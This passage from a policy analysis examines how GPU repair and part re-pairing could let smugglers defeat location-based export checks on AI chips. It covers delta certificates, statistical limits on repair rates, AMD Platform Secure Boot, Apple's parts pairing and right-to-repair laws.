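Suspending the old pair first prevents K1 from having two valid partner dies at once. It also prevents anyone from later using a half-broken D1 as a decoy under its old identity. Suspension does little against a smuggler who has already sold D1, because nobody at site B needs D1 to pass a location check.

Returning the failed part is a much stronger safeguard, since D1 cannot be in the maker's warehouse and at site B at the same time. The maker must still confirm that the returned part is D1, and should have the die sign a challenge instead of relying on a label. Many failed GPUs could probably do this, since many faults are in the memory, but a completely dead die could not, and the maker would have to rely on markings inside the package or some other physical examination.

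Some GPUs will never come back, because couriers lose parcels and some owners destroy failed hardware as a matter of policy. The registry could list these GPUs as missing, and an unusual number of them could be grounds for an inspection. Owners who keep failed disks usually do so because the disks still contain data. That reason is weaker for a GPU, whose main memory loses its contents without power.

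Waiting for approval costs relatively little. Suppose each of 3,300 repairs kept an eight-GPU server idle for one extra day, at $2 per GPU-hour. The fleet would lose about $1.3 million a year, or 0.07% of what it could earn at that price. The operator could avoid this loss if D3 were allowed to compute under a provisional pairing, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days for returning D1.

A second approval helps only if the second approver sees different evidence. If the maker and a regulator's agent both read the same repair ticket, a false ticket deceives them both. The agent should instead see the warehouse's receipt for D1, or the result of its own challenge to K1 and D3.

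### Amending a certificate

A factory certificate that cannot be amended soon goes out of date. Dell's Secured Component Verification compares a server with a signed list of the components that left the factory. According to Dell's 2023 guide, the tool does not support part replacement and reports any change to a listed component as a "Mismatch". Dell's *How to Get Support for Secured Component Verification* likewise excludes from technical support any components added or changed after shipping.

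If each server's certificate listed its eight GPUs and 3.3% of GPUs needed replacing each year, 24% of honestly run servers would no longer match their certificates after one year, and 74% after five. Verifiers would soon start ignoring mismatch warnings.

The Trusted Computing Group's delta certificates record later changes, such as the removal of D1 and the addition of D3, and leave the original certificate unchanged. System integrators, resellers and others can issue them after a machine has left the factory. The verifier starts with the list in the original certificate, applies each change in order, and compares the result with the evidence from the machine.

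Any entity can issue a delta certificate too, so for export control the verifier should presumably reject one signed by the owner alone.

An owner might also withhold a delta certificate. Suppose D1 can no longer compute but can still sign, and D3, which replaced it, has since left the country. A verifier given only the original certificate would accept K1 and D1 as a working pair. The verifier therefore needs a registry that shows the latest amendment for each board.

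### Limits on unusual repair rates

A registry can also look for sites that report too many failures. If an honest site expects *m* replacements a year and failures are independent, the yearly number will vary with a standard deviation of about √*m*. A regulator might investigate any site that exceeds

*m* + 3√*m*

At a site with 1,000 GPUs and a failure rate of 3.3%, *m* is 33 and the limit is 50. A smuggler could therefore add about 17 false repairs in a typical year, or 1.7% of the GPUs, without triggering an investigation. At a site with 64 GPUs, *m* is 2.1 and the limit is 6, which allows about four false repairs, or 6% of the GPUs.

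Uncertainty about real failure rates makes this worse. If the regulator assumes 3.3% but GPUs actually fail at 0.9%, the larger site needs only nine real replacements and can hide 41 false ones. If the regulator adopted the 9% figure, it would set the limit at 118, and the site could hide 109 false replacements, more than a tenth of its GPUs. Good data on replaced parts, which the maker has and outsiders mostly lack, would therefore improve security.

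Failures also cluster, so an honest site may exceed the limit more often than the formula implies. At Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to only seven servers. A site with a bad batch of GPUs would look much like a site with a smuggler, so a rate limit is best used to choose sites for inspection.

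### AMD Platform Secure Boot

Commercial servers have used a binding, AMD's Platform Secure Boot, for several years. It is available on AMD's EPYC server processors and some of its workstation processors. When a server maker enables it, the processor permanently records in fuses which maker's firmware key to accept. After that, the processor starts only with firmware signed by that maker.

In 2020, the server hardware website ServeTheHome asked several companies about the feature. HPE first said that a customer whose motherboard failed could move the processor to another HPE motherboard with signed HPE firmware. HPE later said that its technique differs from Dell's, so its first answer may not describe its own servers accurately, but it illustrates how this kind of binding affects repairs.

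The feature binds a processor to a company's signing key rather than to one motherboard or security chip. This makes repairs easy, because the owner can replace a failed board with another from the same maker without anyone having to approve a new pairing.

It would not meet the binding condition for a location check. In the running case, D1 would work in any board from the same maker at site B, and Board 1 at site A would accept any D2 that carried the same maker's lock. The feature better suits the purposes its users give for it. Dell told ServeTheHome that the feature mitigates advanced persistent threats, meaning attackers who stay hidden for a long time, in firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Using PSB on Threadripper and EPYC Systems To Reduce CPU Tampering* describes Lenovo's use of it as a way to reduce processor theft.

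### Apple's parts pairing

Apple's iPhones show what can go wrong when a pairing covers a small chip but not the part that matters. Apple pairs several components with each phone. It pairs the fingerprint sensor using a key that the factory puts in both the sensor and the phone's security processor, much like the shared pairing key for K1 and D1.

The original screen of the iPhone 13, released in 2021, had a small chip attached that identified it to the phone. Independent repairers found that Face ID, the phone's face recognition, stopped working after a screen replacement unless they had access to Apple's software or moved the chip from the old screen to the new one. After complaints, Apple said it would change the software so that repairers no longer had to move the chip.

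The phone authenticated the chip correctly, but nothing tied the chip to the screen beside it. Repair shops openly moved the chip from one screen to another for ordinary customers, which is a transplant in the sense used here, with the screen in the place of D1. The key holder in an AI server may be harder to move, but the episode is good evidence that commercial workshops will move an identity chip when the pairing makes it worthwhile, and that they don't need a laboratory to do it.

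Apple has since loosened its pairing. In 2024 it announced that recent iPhones would accept used genuine parts and calibrate them after installation. It also extended Activation Lock, its anti-theft system, to parts, so that a part from a phone reported lost is not fully calibrated in another phone. A GPU registry could similarly let owners reuse legitimate spares but block the pairing of any die listed as missing.

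### Repairers, resale and the law

Repairers and second-hand dealers object that pairing turns working hardware into waste. A processor from a retired server may not start in another maker's board, and a buyer often cannot tell before trying. ServeTheHome argues that the AMD feature severely shortens the useful life of systems, which harms the environment. A reader's comment on its article *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* calls the feature an attempt to kill the whole second-hand market. A later ServeTheHome article says that the check makes less sense once an owner has moved the processor on purpose, and that reuse helps people who cannot afford new systems.

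The objection applies to AI hardware too. Data centres retire GPUs that still work, and smaller companies and universities buy them. If only the maker could approve a new pair, it could charge for each approval, refuse parts from a competitor's repair shop, or stop supporting older models so that customers would buy new ones.

Right-to-repair laws restrict parts pairing in some places, but they apply to few of the GPUs that a location check would cover. Oregon's law, in force since January 2025, prohibits makers from using parts pairing to block or degrade a working replacement part. It applies to electronics that people generally buy for personal or household use, so it does not cover a rack of AI servers.

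Colorado's law, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar prohibition. As enacted, it defines covered equipment by its digital electronics, not by household use, so it may well apply to servers. But it protects owners in Colorado, while export checks concern GPUs abroad. A federal tracking rule would also generally override a conflicting state law. Colorado's law could still matter indirectly, because a manufacturer that sells the same board everywhere may design it to comply.

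The European Union's repair directive, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, covers only goods that consumers have bought, so it excludes a company that runs a data centre. For the products it lists, which include servers and data storage products, it prohibits hardware or software techniques that impede repair unless legitimate and objective reasons justify them.

An older EU ecodesign regulation applies to business servers, with some exemptions. It prohibits fastening and sealing methods that prevent people from removing parts such as processors, motherboards and graphics cards for repair or reuse. A pairing record or pairing key seems compatible with that rule, but a sealed enclosure, which is already harder to service, might not be.

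Makers reasonably reply that pairing protects customers from tampered firmware and stolen parts, but this does not explain why only the maker should be able to approve a repair. Export control gives a better reason to restrict re-pairing, because a seller who can re-pair a GPU without anyone's approval can also hide where it went. Regulators could reduce the harm to honest owners by requiring makers to approve re-pairings promptly, at cost, and for independent workshops as well as their own. A location binding also need not stop D1 from computing, the way AMD's feature stops a processor in the wrong board. A second-hand GPU without a valid pair could then still work, and its buyer would lose nothing in places where no rule required a location check.
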